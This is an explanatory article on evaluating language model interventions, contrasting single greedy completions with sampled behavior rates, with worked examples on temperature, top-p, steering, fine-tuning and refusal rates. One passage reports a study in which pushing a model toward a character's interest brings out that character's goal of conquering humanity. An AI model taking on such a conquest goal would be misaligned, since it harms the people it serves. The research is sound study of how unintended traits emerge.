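# Judging whether an intervention changed a language model's behavior: one greedy completion or many samples

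## Interventions, output distributions and greedy decoding

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. An intervention is a deliberate attempt to change an existing model's behavior, such as by training it further, rewriting the instructions that precede the user's message, or altering its internal computations while it runs. To show that an intervention worked, researchers often print the model's replies to the same prompt before and after the change. Both replies usually come from greedy decoding, a setting that removes chance from the choice of words, and together they make a greedy pair.

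A model has a probability distribution over an enormous number of possible replies to a prompt, and the intervention changes that distribution. A pair of greedy completions, one from before the intervention and one from after, shows only one reply from each distribution.

### How a completion comes about

Models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or spaces. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words: "all", "the", "your" and "that". The network gives each word a raw score, called a logit. Here the logits are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit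 and dividing each result by the total. The results are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.49, so "all" gets a probability of 3.32 / 7.49, or 0.44.

A decoding rule picks one token from this distribution. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, and so on until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The finished text is the completion. Since every token depends on all the earlier ones, the probability of a whole completion y₁, …, yₘ after a prompt x is a product:

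P(y₁, …, yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The output distribution is the full set of these probabilities, one for each possible completion. It is too large to write out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ sequences of just twenty tokens. So without further knowledge about the distribution, the only way to learn about it is to sample completions and look at them, as Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) point out in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*.

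### Greedy decoding, temperature and top-p

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. In the example, it always picks "all", although that word has a probability of only 0.44 and more than half of sampled continuations would begin with another word.

The greedy completion is not always the most probable completion either. Suppose the most likely word after "all" is "the", with probability 0.5, and the most likely word after "the" is "fish", with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding produces "all the", which has probability 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. "The fish" has a higher probability, 0.33 × 0.9, or about 0.30, but greedy decoding misses it because it chooses the first word without taking into account the probabilities of the words that could follow.

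Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. Two settings reshape the probabilities before the draw. Temperature, written T, divides every logit before the softmax:

probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the logits are unchanged. At T = 0.5 they double, to 2.4, 1.8, 0.2 and −1.0. Their exponentials are 11.02, 6.05, 1.22 and 0.37, which sum to 18.66, so the probability of "all" rises to 0.59. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities, so "all" goes from 1.35 times as probable as "the" to 1.82 times. Jurafsky and Martin also compute the example at T = 0.1, where "all" has probability 0.95, and at T = 10, where the four words are nearly equally probable.

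The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that accepts a temperature of zero usually handles it as a special case, switching to greedy or near-greedy decoding. So in practice, "greedy" and "temperature zero" refer to the same setting.

Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest and rescales. With p = 0.9 and T = 1, the first two words of the example add up to only 0.77, so top-p also keeps "your" and drops "that". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced the method to suppress the long tail of improbable tokens, which are individually rare but together come up often enough to derail a text.

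| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The columns are different distributions from the same network. Without the decoding settings, neither the output distribution nor the frequency of a behavior is well defined. Ordinary users are least likely to encounter the greedy distribution. Jurafsky and Martin write that practitioners do not use greedy decoding with large language models, because the text is generic and repetitive, and that sampling is the usual method. Some providers no longer let users choose these settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores any temperature or top-p value in a request.

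### Three kinds of intervention

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) divides methods for adapting a trained model into fine-tuning, prompting and generation-time control. Steering belongs to the third group. All three act on the product formula above, but at different places.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, applied one intervention of each kind to the same model. They first trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents about invented characters, including Quanquer, an alien who studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. After this training alone, none of 100 sampled replies named conquest as the model's goal. The researchers then pushed the model only toward an interest in quantum mechanics, to see whether it would also express a wish for conquest.

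A steering vector is added to a model's hidden state, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a token. Researchers commonly build a vector for a behavior by averaging the hidden states over replies that show the behavior and subtracting the average over replies that do not. During generation, they multiply the vector v by a strength α and add it to the hidden state h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The model's weights do not change, and setting α to zero undoes the intervention. Hahm and colleagues built their vectors from up to 500 sampled replies of each kind and tried all 32 layers with a range of strengths. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered small models between answering from memory and copying from a supplied text, and found that the quality of the generated text collapsed at strengths of plus or minus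 100.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. This changes its weights, and therefore its next-token probabilities for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the examples. Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, a common variant that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Their examples were 1,000 questions about research interests, each with an answer that named quantum mechanics and quantum computing. After fine-tuning, the trait that the examples never mentioned appeared in 49% to 93% of the model's sampled replies across their three invented characters.

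A system prompt is text that a model's operator places before the user's message to set a role, a tone or rules. It doesn't directly change weights or activations, but enters the formula as part of the context on which every token depends. It can be a single sentence or run to 1,700 words, the length Jurafsky and Martin give for the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Hahm and colleagues wrote three one-sentence versions for Quanquer. "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing" brought out the conquest goal in 62% of replies. A version about an "overwhelming interest" gave 58%, and one that called the subject the model's "strongest interest" gave 21%. Unless researchers have tested several wordings, a claim about "the effect of a system prompt" therefore applies only to the wording they used.

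### The behavior rate

Calculating percentages like these requires a scorer, a rule for deciding which completions count. The scorer may be a string match, a trained classifier, a human reader or another language model acting as a judge. Hahm and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each reply and a written criterion, and counted only the replies it labeled "yes". Farahani and colleagues could check for an exact match because their questions have short factual answers.

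Write B(y) = 1 if the scorer finds the behavior in completion y, and B(y) = 0 if it does not. The behavior rate for a prompt x is the probability that a sampled completion shows the behavior:

r(x) = Σ P(y | x) × B(y), summed over all completions y

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this quantity the "elicitation probability". It can be estimated by sampling many completions of x and taking the fraction that show the behavior. A single completion gives an estimate of either 0 or 1, even when the true probability is in between. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with probabilities above 0 but below 0.01, including attempts to extract dangerous instructions that the model almost always refused.

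For one prompt, the effect of an intervention is the rate with it minus the rate without it, under the same decoding settings:

effect on x = r₁(x) − r₀(x)

Here x is the user's prompt. If the intervention is a system prompt, it belongs to the condition labeled 1 and not to x.

A claim that steering makes a model more honest, or that fine-tuning makes it flatter its users, concerns a population of prompts, such as the questions that customers send to a service. The effect on the population is the average of r₁(x) − r₀(x) over prompts drawn from it. Suppose an intervention raises the behavior rate from 0.10 to 0.40 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 on another. The effects are +0.30 and −0.10, and if those two prompts were the whole population, the average effect would be +0.10. Effects also differ like this in practice. Braun reports that steering vectors often work on average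 but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on some inputs. Scores vary among samples from one prompt (within-prompt variance), and rates vary from one prompt to the next (between-prompt variance).

An average also doesn't show how the behavior is spread across prompts. A population rate of 1% can mean that every prompt produces the behavior 1% of the time, or that one prompt in a hundred produces it every time and the rest never do. A user who keeps repeating an ordinary request would see the behavior occasionally in the first case, and either every time or never in the second.

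### One greedy completion, or one on each of several hundred prompts

People use "greedy evaluation" for two different procedures. In one, a researcher shows a greedy pair for a single prompt, with one completion from each condition. In the other, the researcher generates a greedy pair for each of several hundred prompts and compares the fractions of completions that show the behavior in each condition. The first procedure produces two yes-or-no observations about the same prompt, while the second produces 1,000 observations from 500 prompts and gives information about how the intervention's effect varies across the population of prompts.

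An output can still have a probability under deterministic decoding if the prompts vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran small models at temperature zero, so each input had exactly one output and all the randomness came from the inputs. They set out to estimate the probability that a randomly drawn input would produce a given token, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

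Greedy decoding over many prompts estimates the share of prompts whose greedy completion shows the behavior. That share can differ from the behavior rate under sampling. For example, if each of 400 prompts has a behavior rate of 0.30 at temperature 1, but none of their greedy completions shows the behavior, the greedy share is 0% while the behavior rate is 30%. Adding 4,000 prompts of the same kind would make the estimate of the greedy share more precise but would not move it closer to 30%.

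*Behavioral Couplings* reports both sampled and greedy results. For the fine-tuned and prompted models, Hahm and colleagues sampled ten completions on each of ten questions, at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.8. For steering, they generated one greedy completion on each of ten questions. Their highest figure for Quanquer under steering, 90%, is therefore nine completions out of ten at the best combination of layer and strength, while the 62% under a system prompt is 62 sampled completions out of 100. Both figures are evidence that the conquest goal emerged, but it would be a mistake to compare them to decide which intervention is stronger.

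Greedy evaluation over many prompts is still common in steering research. Farahani and colleagues used greedy decoding in all their steering experiments to keep sampling noise out of the comparison. They used 2,000 examples per dataset for overall trends and 300 for the detailed sweeps over layers and strengths. *UniSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering models from text descriptions, lists a temperature of 0 for four of its five generation benchmarks and 1.0 for the fifth, a test of personas. Such results are based on far more than a single pair of greedy completions, but they don't show how often the steered model would exhibit the behavior when users sample from it.

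## What a pair of greedy completions can and cannot show

At each step, greedy decoding picks the token with the highest probability, no matter how high that probability is or how close the second-highest is. If the two completions in a greedy pair differ, and each would come out the same on a second run, the intervention changed which token ranked first at the point where they diverge. If the completions are identical, the same token ranked first at every step. In either case, the probabilities may have changed a little or a lot.

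### A behavior decided by one token

Suppose a model must answer a question with a single token, either "yes" or "no", and "yes" is the behavior of interest. Let p be the probability of "yes". At temperature 1, the model answers "yes" at rate p. The greedy answer is "yes" if p is above 0.5 and "no" if p is below it.

| p before | p after | Change in behavior rate | Greedy pair |
|---|---|---|---|
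| 0.02 | 0.45 | +0.43 | no, no |
| 0.49 | 0.51 | +0.02 | no, yes |
| 0.55 | 0.98 | +0.43 | yes, yes |

Suppose an intervention raises the probability that a model answers "yes" to a yes/no question from 0.02 to 0.45. The expected number of "yes" answers in 1,000 samples rises from 20 to 450, but the greedy completion is "no" both before and after. If the probability instead rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the expected number only goes from 490 to 510, but the greedy completion changes from "no" to "yes", which looks like a complete reversal.

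When there are only two possible tokens, a pair of greedy completions limits how large the effect can be and, if the completions differ, shows its direction. "No, no" means that the probability of "yes" was at most 0.5 both before and after the intervention, so the behavior rate changed by no more than 0.5 in either direction. "No, yes" means that the rate went up, by anything from almost 0 to 1.

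The gap between greedy and sampled behavior also depends on the sampling temperature. A "yes" with probability 0.45 at temperature 1 has probability 0.40 at temperature 0.5 and 0.12 at temperature 0.1. A greedy "no" therefore describes the model fairly well at a very low temperature but poorly at temperature 1.

### Several wordings of one behavior

Most behaviors can begin in more than one way. A model can comply with a request by opening with "Sure", "Here", "Certainly", "First" or the title of the requested document. Greedy decoding compares the probabilities of these openings individually, without adding them up.

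Suppose that after an intervention, one refusal opening has probability 0.30 and seven compliant openings have probability 0.10 each, and that every reply continues as it began. The greedy completion is a refusal, but 70% of samples comply. If the model used that same refusal opening 95% of the time before the intervention and complied otherwise, both greedy completions would be refusals even though compliance had risen from 5% to 70%.

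When compliance can be worded in several ways, the greedy completion can also switch from refusal to compliance while the compliance rate falls. In the same distribution, refusal has probability 0.30 and seven compliant openings have 0.10 each. If an intervention raises refusal to 0.35, raises "Sure" to 0.41 and lowers the other six compliant openings to 0.04 each, the greedy completion changes from a refusal to "Sure", but the compliance rate falls from 70% to 65%. Fine-tuning on examples that all open with the same word could plausibly do this, because it would concentrate the probability of many wordings on one.

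Refusals are a realistic case of a behavior with one dominant wording. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct harmful requests from a public benchmark. Of its 91 refusals under greedy decoding, 87 began with "I'm sorry, but I". For each of seven models, they also drew ten samples at temperature 1.0 for each prompt the model had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 3% to 17% of these prompts produced at least one coherent reply that was not a refusal.

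For most of those prompts, then, the greedy refusal did reflect a high refusal rate, and the 0.30 in the invented example would be unusual. But ten samples can miss occasional compliance. If a model complies with a prompt 10% of the time, all ten samples will be refusals about 35% of the time.

A sample can also show the same behavior as the greedy completion in different words. At temperature 2.0, 43% of Qwen2.5's samples on prompts it refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy opening within four tokens, but Howard and colleagues found that about half of those were still refusals, worded differently. Differences in wording between the samples and the greedy text are therefore not evidence that the behavior rate is low.

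### A steered model that chose to wait

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2024) reports the next-token probabilities behind one steering demonstration, so readers can compare the printed answer with the distribution it came from. The researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward myopia, a preference for immediate rewards. They used contrastive activation addition, building the steering vector from prompts with myopic and non-myopic answers.

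The prompt pushed in the opposite direction from the steering. The system prompt was "You are farsighted and think a lot about the long-term". The user offered a choice between a new car now and a better one in a year, and the prompt supplied the start of the reply: "As a farsighted individual, I would prefer the". The steered model continued with "latter option", which meant waiting a year. A reader with only this text would conclude that the steering had failed.

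The table groups each model's ten most probable next tokens by the choice they point to, and gives the total probability of each group:

| Choice | Steered model | Baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| Car now | 0.561 ("immediate" 0.39, "shorter" 0.10, "short" 0.06, three others 0.011) | none in the top ten |
| Wait a year | 0.394 ("latter" 0.39, "later" 0.004) | 0.555 ("latter" 0.307, "wait" 0.139, five others 0.109) |
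| Unclear | 0.034 ("option" 0.03, "new" 0.004) | 0.404 ("option" 0.387, two others 0.017) |

In the steered model, the clearly short-term tokens at this position ("immediate", "shorter", "short", "former", "instant" and "sooner") have a total probability of about 0.56. In the baseline, such tokens total at most about 0.04, because the top ten tokens include none of them and add up to 0.959. Steering therefore made a short-term word much more likely, but the printed answer was still to wait. This is also a case of competing wordings, since nearly all the probability of the long-term choice was on "latter", while that of the short-term choice was divided among several words.

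The printed answer, however, was a single sample, not a greedy completion. In an appendix, Pres and colleagues list temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 and a random seed of 42. These settings keep only "latter", "immediate", "shorter" and "short". After rescaling, the three short-term words have a combined probability of about 0.59, so another seed would more likely than not have produced one of them. We can't work out the greedy answer from the table, because "latter" and "immediate" are tied at 0.39 to two decimal places.

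The table covers one token of one prompt. It doesn't give the behavior rate even for that prompt, because the baseline's most probable token, "option", could lead to "option of waiting" or "option to have a new car now". To find out how often each model chooses the car now, someone would have to sample and score complete answers. The table does show that a single completion, greedy or sampled, can hide a large change in the distribution.

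### How an early token decides the rest

Replies are longer than one token, and each token chosen limits what can follow. The invented tree below has two steps. The number in brackets is each token's probability given the tokens before it.

| First token | Second token | Probability of the string | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (0.6) | can't (0.5) | 0.30 | refusal |
| I (0.6) | can (0.3) | 0.18 | compliance |
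| I (0.6) | will (0.2) | 0.12 | compliance |
| Sure (0.4) | here's (0.9) | 0.36 | compliance |
| Sure (0.4) | thing (0.1) | 0.04 | compliance |

Greedy decoding picks "I" and then "can't", a string with probability 0.30. As with "The fish" earlier, it misses the most probable string, which is "Sure, here's", at 0.36. Here it also misses the most common behavior, since 70% of samples comply.

Now suppose that an intervention lowers the probability of "I" from 0.60 to 0.49 and changes nothing else. The greedy completion becomes "Sure, here's", so the pair shows a switch from refusal to compliance. But the refusal rate has fallen only from 0.30 to about 0.25 (0.49 × 0.5). The pair makes this small shift look like a total change because one early token was near a tie.

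An intervention can also change a branch that greedy decoding never enters. Suppose the first-step probabilities stay the same, but 90% of replies beginning with "Sure" now continue with "but I can't". The refusal rate rises from 0.30 to 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66, while the greedy completion is still "I can't".

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that real models have such forks, where replacing one token with a probable alternative changes the outcome of everything after it. In one of its examples, a model is asked about the current British head of state and, reasoning step by step, writes "The current year is". Whether the next token is 2021 or 2024 can change the final answer. The paper predicts that most tokens affect only the surface of the text, so forks would be rare, but a pair of greedy completions doesn't show whether either one passed through a fork.

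Printing the most probable completion instead of the greedy one is impractical, because finding the most probable one for certain would take an exhaustive search. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Beam Search*, no foreseeable computer could do that even for texts of ten tokens.

Finding the most probable reply would also not answer the question about behavior. A reply of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, so users may almost never see even the most probable reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the most probable string is the right choice only under a loss function that treats every other string as equally wrong, so that a close paraphrase counts as just as bad as a reply that does the opposite. It also notes that if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts, a model that always writes it over-represents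 it.

### Averages over many prompts

Generating a greedy pair for each of several hundred prompts removes the dependence on a single prompt, but greedy decoding still rounds each prompt's behavior rate to 0 or 1 before it enters the average. When the choice between two tokens decides the behavior, the change in the greedy average equals the share of prompts whose rate rose above 0.5 minus the share whose rate fell below it.

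The size of that change depends on the starting rates. In each row of the following table, the intervention raises the behavior rate by 0.10 on every prompt.

| Rates before, evenly spread | Rates after | True change | Greedy share before | Greedy share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | +10 points | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | +10 points | 0% | 100% |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.0 | +10 points | 44% | 56% |

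The greedy average gives about the right answer when the rates are spread over nearly the whole range, but it can miss the effect or make it look ten times as large when they are bunched together.

Researchers often choose temperature zero to reduce noise. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against this unless the purpose is to study the model at temperature zero, and gives two calculations to explain why. Both use a test of true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token, where each question has its own probability of a correct answer at temperature 1.

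In one calculation, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across prompts, so their mean is 1/2 and their variance is 1/12. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every probability below it becomes 0. The mean is still 1/2, but because half the probabilities are now 0 and half are 1, the variance between prompts triples to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The variance within each prompt falls to zero.

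Greedy decoding exchanges within-prompt variance for between-prompt variance, which is a bad trade because more samples per question can reduce only the former. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 under either method, so greedy decoding gains nothing here. With many answers per question, the variance under sampling falls toward 1/12, while under greedy decoding it stays at 1/4 however often the researcher repeats the run.

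In Miller's other calculation, the probabilities are uniform between 1/3 and 1, with a mean of 2/3 and a variance of (2/3)²/12 = 1/27. Three-quarters of that range is above 0.5, so at temperature zero the mean score becomes 3/4 and the variance becomes 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16, about five times as large. Greedy decoding has also raised the mean by about eight percentage points, and adding questions would not correct that shift.

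Real behavior rates are often less evenly spread than this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through Llama 3.1 8B twenty times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. All twenty labels were the same for 68% of the prompts, while fewer than 80% of the labels agreed for 14.3% of them.

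Rounding a rate near 0 or 1 changes it little, so a greedy reply would have been a reasonable guide for most of these prompts. The unstable prompts were concentrated in certain topics. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, 89% fell below the 80% line. A greedy comparison would therefore be a poor way to test an intervention on how a model handles copyrighted text, even if it works well for the same model's refusals to help with hacking.

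### Greedy and sampled scores on benchmarks

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the broadest early measurement of the gap between greedy and sampled scores in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They tested GPT-4-Turbo and six smaller open-weight models with greedy decoding and with 16 to 128 samples per question at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0. The table gives the greedy score minus the sampled average, in points.

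| Benchmark | What it tests | Smallest to largest difference across seven models | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, greedy | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | open-ended instructions | −2.4 to +2.4 | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard | difficult technical requests | −0.1 to +7.6 | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| MixEval | mostly short factual answers | −0.2 to +2.1 | 74.6 | 72.5 |
| MMLU-Redux | multiple-choice knowledge | −2.9 to +2.7 | 47.8 | 50.7 |
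| GSM8K | grade-school mathematics | +0.7 to +11.5 | 67.6 | 64.4 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | +5.5 to +26.7 | 58.5 | 31.8 |

The gaps between greedy and sampled scores are small where answers are short and constrained, and large for mathematics and code. Song and colleagues write that the reason greedy decoding usually scores higher is unknown. Part of the reason may be that when a problem has one correct answer and many different wrong ones, the correct answer can rank first even with a low probability. In longer outputs such as programs, sampling at full temperature also has many chances to pick an improbable token that breaks the result.

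One of their examples fits the first explanation. A boy's parents have paid $60 for ten karate classes and will not sign him up again if the cost comes to more than $10 per class, and the question is how many classes he can miss. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 4, under greedy decoding, but 89% of 128 samples were wrong. The four wrong samples they print give the answers 10, 1, 16 and 9.

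Even the greedy success is doubtful. The boy must attend at least six classes to keep the cost to at most $10 each, so he can miss four. The greedy solution divides $60 by ten to get $6 per class, then subtracts the 6 from the number of classes. This gives the right number by invalid reasoning, and the scorer counts it as correct because it checks only the final answer.

The gap between greedy and sampled scores cancels out of a before-and-after comparison only if it is the same in both conditions, and it varies between models. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is 10.3 points ahead of Yi-1.5-6B-Chat under greedy decoding (58.5 against 48.2) but 3.9 points behind it under sampling (31.8 against 35.7). HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the greedy lead is imprecise, but a before-and-after comparison with these numbers would lead to opposite conclusions depending on the decoding rule.

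An intervention can also change how concentrated the distribution is. Song and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with versions trained further on human preferences with methods such as direct preference optimization. On several benchmarks, these versions' scores varied less between sampled runs. A greedy pair cannot show such a change because it contains only one completion from each condition.

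These models date from 2024 or earlier, and later measurements differ on the size of the gap. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) tested a system combining several models on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark. The system scored 80.44% with greedy decoding and 79.30% with the models' default sampling settings, mostly temperature 1.0. So the gap can be small for code, at least with stronger models.

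Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, found that greedy and sampled scores were close for one model and far apart for another. They trained two small models on mathematics problems and scored each trained version on six benchmarks, once with greedy decoding and once with four samples per problem at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, every trained version's greedy average was within 1.7 points of its sampled average. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which writes long chains of reasoning, the greedy averages were 10.5 to 17.7 points lower than the sampled averages.

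Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to repetition. Under greedy decoding, the DeepSeek model often repeats the same text until it reaches the length limit. Sampling can break the repetition because it eventually picks a different token. However, the limit was 12,288 tokens for the greedy runs and 32,768 for the sampled ones, which may account for some of the gap.

Their results also show how the apparent effect of an intervention, in this case training, depends on the decoding rule. They trained ten versions of the DeepSeek model, with different methods of choosing the training problems, and scored the trained and untrained models under both rules. The gains over the untrained model were between 3.0 and 4.5 points under sampling and between 0.6 and 7.4 points under greedy decoding. Training on the full dataset produced the smallest gain of the ten under sampling and the largest under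 greedy decoding. The standard deviation across training seeds was as high as 9.6 points under greedy decoding but never above 1.7 under sampling, so the greedy ranking of the ten versions is probably mostly noise.

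## Deciding whether one completion per condition is enough

Whether one greedy completion per condition is enough depends on what a researcher wants to claim, so the researcher should decide on the claim before choosing decoding settings. Jo and Wilson (2025) make a similar argument about benchmarks in *Position*. An accuracy score is an inference that presupposes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task, although researchers often present it as a direct measurement.

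Suppose that a model refuses a request under greedy decoding and that, after a researcher adds a steering vector, it complies. The researcher could make any of five claims about this pair:

- The steered model can comply with the request.
- Steering changed the model's greedy reply to the request.
- Steering made compliance with the request more frequent.
- Steering eliminated refusals of the request.
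- Steering makes the model comply with requests of this kind.

How much evidence a claim needs depends on whether it concerns one particular text or how often something happens, whether it covers one prompt or a population of prompts, and which decoding settings it is supposed to hold under. A claim about one text, from one prompt, at temperature zero needs only one greedy completion per condition, provided each comes out the same when repeated. A claim about frequency usually needs many samples or the underlying token probabilities. A claim about a population of prompts needs many prompts under any decoding rule.

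### What each claim needs

A single completion proves that the model can produce that text, but "capability" usually means more than this. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and one success doesn't show reliability.

The refusal before steering is much weaker evidence that the original model could not comply. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how four models' chances of solving individual problems depend on temperature, typically drawing 1,500 samples per problem at each of 16 or more temperatures. For one common kind of problem, the success rate was 0 at temperature zero but peaked at a temperature just above zero. These were mostly easy problems, where a little randomness was enough to get the model off a wrong path.

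An intervention could turn a failed greedy completion into a success by slightly disturbing the computation, without teaching the model anything. To claim that only the changed model can produce an output, a researcher has to sample the original model many times without getting that output.

One greedy completion per condition best supports the claim that the greedy reply changed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this reply is repeatable as long as the weights, prompt, settings and numerical environment stay the same. In practice, the numerical environment can vary. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), rerunning the same model under the same conditions reproduced only 12% to 58% of greedy responses exactly and changed 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts. A researcher should therefore generate each completion more than once before attributing a difference to steering.

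Comparing one greedy completion from each condition does not show whether the behavior became more frequent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested small models whose training data included false answers. At 12 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 46.7% of test problems under greedy decoding, while those trained with coherent errors solved 31.7%. But a measure based on the probabilities of true and false answers showed no preference for the truth at that size. According to the paper, the correct answer can become the most likely one merely because the probability of a false answer is split among more alternatives.

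A claim about how often a behavior occurs needs multiple samples from each condition, unless a single token decides the behavior. In that case, Miller recommends using the token's probability directly where it is available.

The claim that refusals are gone needs the most evidence. A model can comply in its greedy completion and still refuse in many samples, and even a long run of samples without a refusal only puts an upper limit on the refusal rate. Low rates can matter too, because a behavior with a rate of 0.001 would occur about 1,000 times in a million conversations.

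A claim about a kind of request needs many prompts, but one greedy completion per prompt and condition can be enough. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. They scored each answer by its distance from the answers of Democratic-leaning Americans. The opening sentence increased this distance by an average of 0.148 with one sample per question at temperature 1, 0.150 with four samples, and 0.148 with one greedy completion. Greedy decoding rounds each question's answer rates to 0 or 1, but this lost little because repeated samples usually gave the same answer.

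Agreement was worse for a small effect. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat instead, the average shift was −0.010 with one sample, 0.000 with four and −0.012 with greedy decoding. A reader with only the greedy result would have inferred a slight move toward the Democratic answers, but that shift disappeared when Törnberg and Schimmel averaged over four samples.

### Testing the reasons for greedy decoding

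Researchers have good reasons to use greedy decoding, but most of these reasons are much stronger for greedy completions on many prompts than for a single pair of completions.

One reason to use a single greedy completion is that it makes cause and effect easier to identify. In *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for a competition on cultural knowledge, with questions such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. They used a vector for the language of the region each question was about. They decoded at temperature zero because sampling would add variance that "can obscure whether performance changes are caused by the intervention". Random variation could hide a real effect or mimic one, which is also why Farahani and colleagues avoided sampling.

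If two greedy completions of a single prompt differ and both are repeatable, the intervention caused the difference. But it may only have tipped a near tie between two tokens, which a meaningless vector could also do. Al Ghussin and colleagues tested this by steering with random vectors at the same layers and strength as their language vectors. Averaged over four random vectors, the effects stayed close to zero, while the effects of the language vectors were more spread out and included some marked losses of accuracy. They conclude that random disturbance doesn't fully explain the language vectors' effects, but that these vectors don't reliably help.

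That control was informative because it averaged over many questions. Steering raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points for any one region and lowered it for some, so a single question where steering corrected the answer would have provided almost no evidence.

In the multiple-choice part of the competition, they computed the log-probability of each of the four answer letters and picked the highest. They could instead have averaged the probability of the correct letter. That would also have avoided sampling noise, and it would have shown changes too small to alter which letter ranked first.

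In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods of controlling a model. They used greedy decoding only to measure how much a method's effect depends on which training examples it receives, and sampled at temperature 1.0 whenever else the tested models generated text. For the greedy measurement, they trained each method on five different sets of 24 examples per concept, tested all five versions on the same 20 prompts, and calculated the standard deviation of the improvement across the five versions.

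Greedy decoding makes sense here because sampling noise inflates a standard deviation instead of averaging out. Suppose a yes-or-no behavior had a rate of 0.5 on every prompt, whichever training set the method received. The training sets would then be equivalent, but with one sample on each of 20 prompts, the five averages would still have a typical spread of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 0.11. Greedy decoding removes this spurious spread, although it can add some of its own when a tiny difference between training sets flips a near-tied token. The same reasoning supports using greedy decoding on many prompts, and Yang and colleagues repeated the measurement for 50 concepts.

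Low cost is a more practical reason to use one completion. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who use models to estimate properties of words, recommends temperature zero for reproducibility when resources are too limited for several runs. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had models translate sentences from English into 29 languages and back. They ran this test only at temperature zero because adding three runs at each model's default temperature would have roughly quadrupled the cost.

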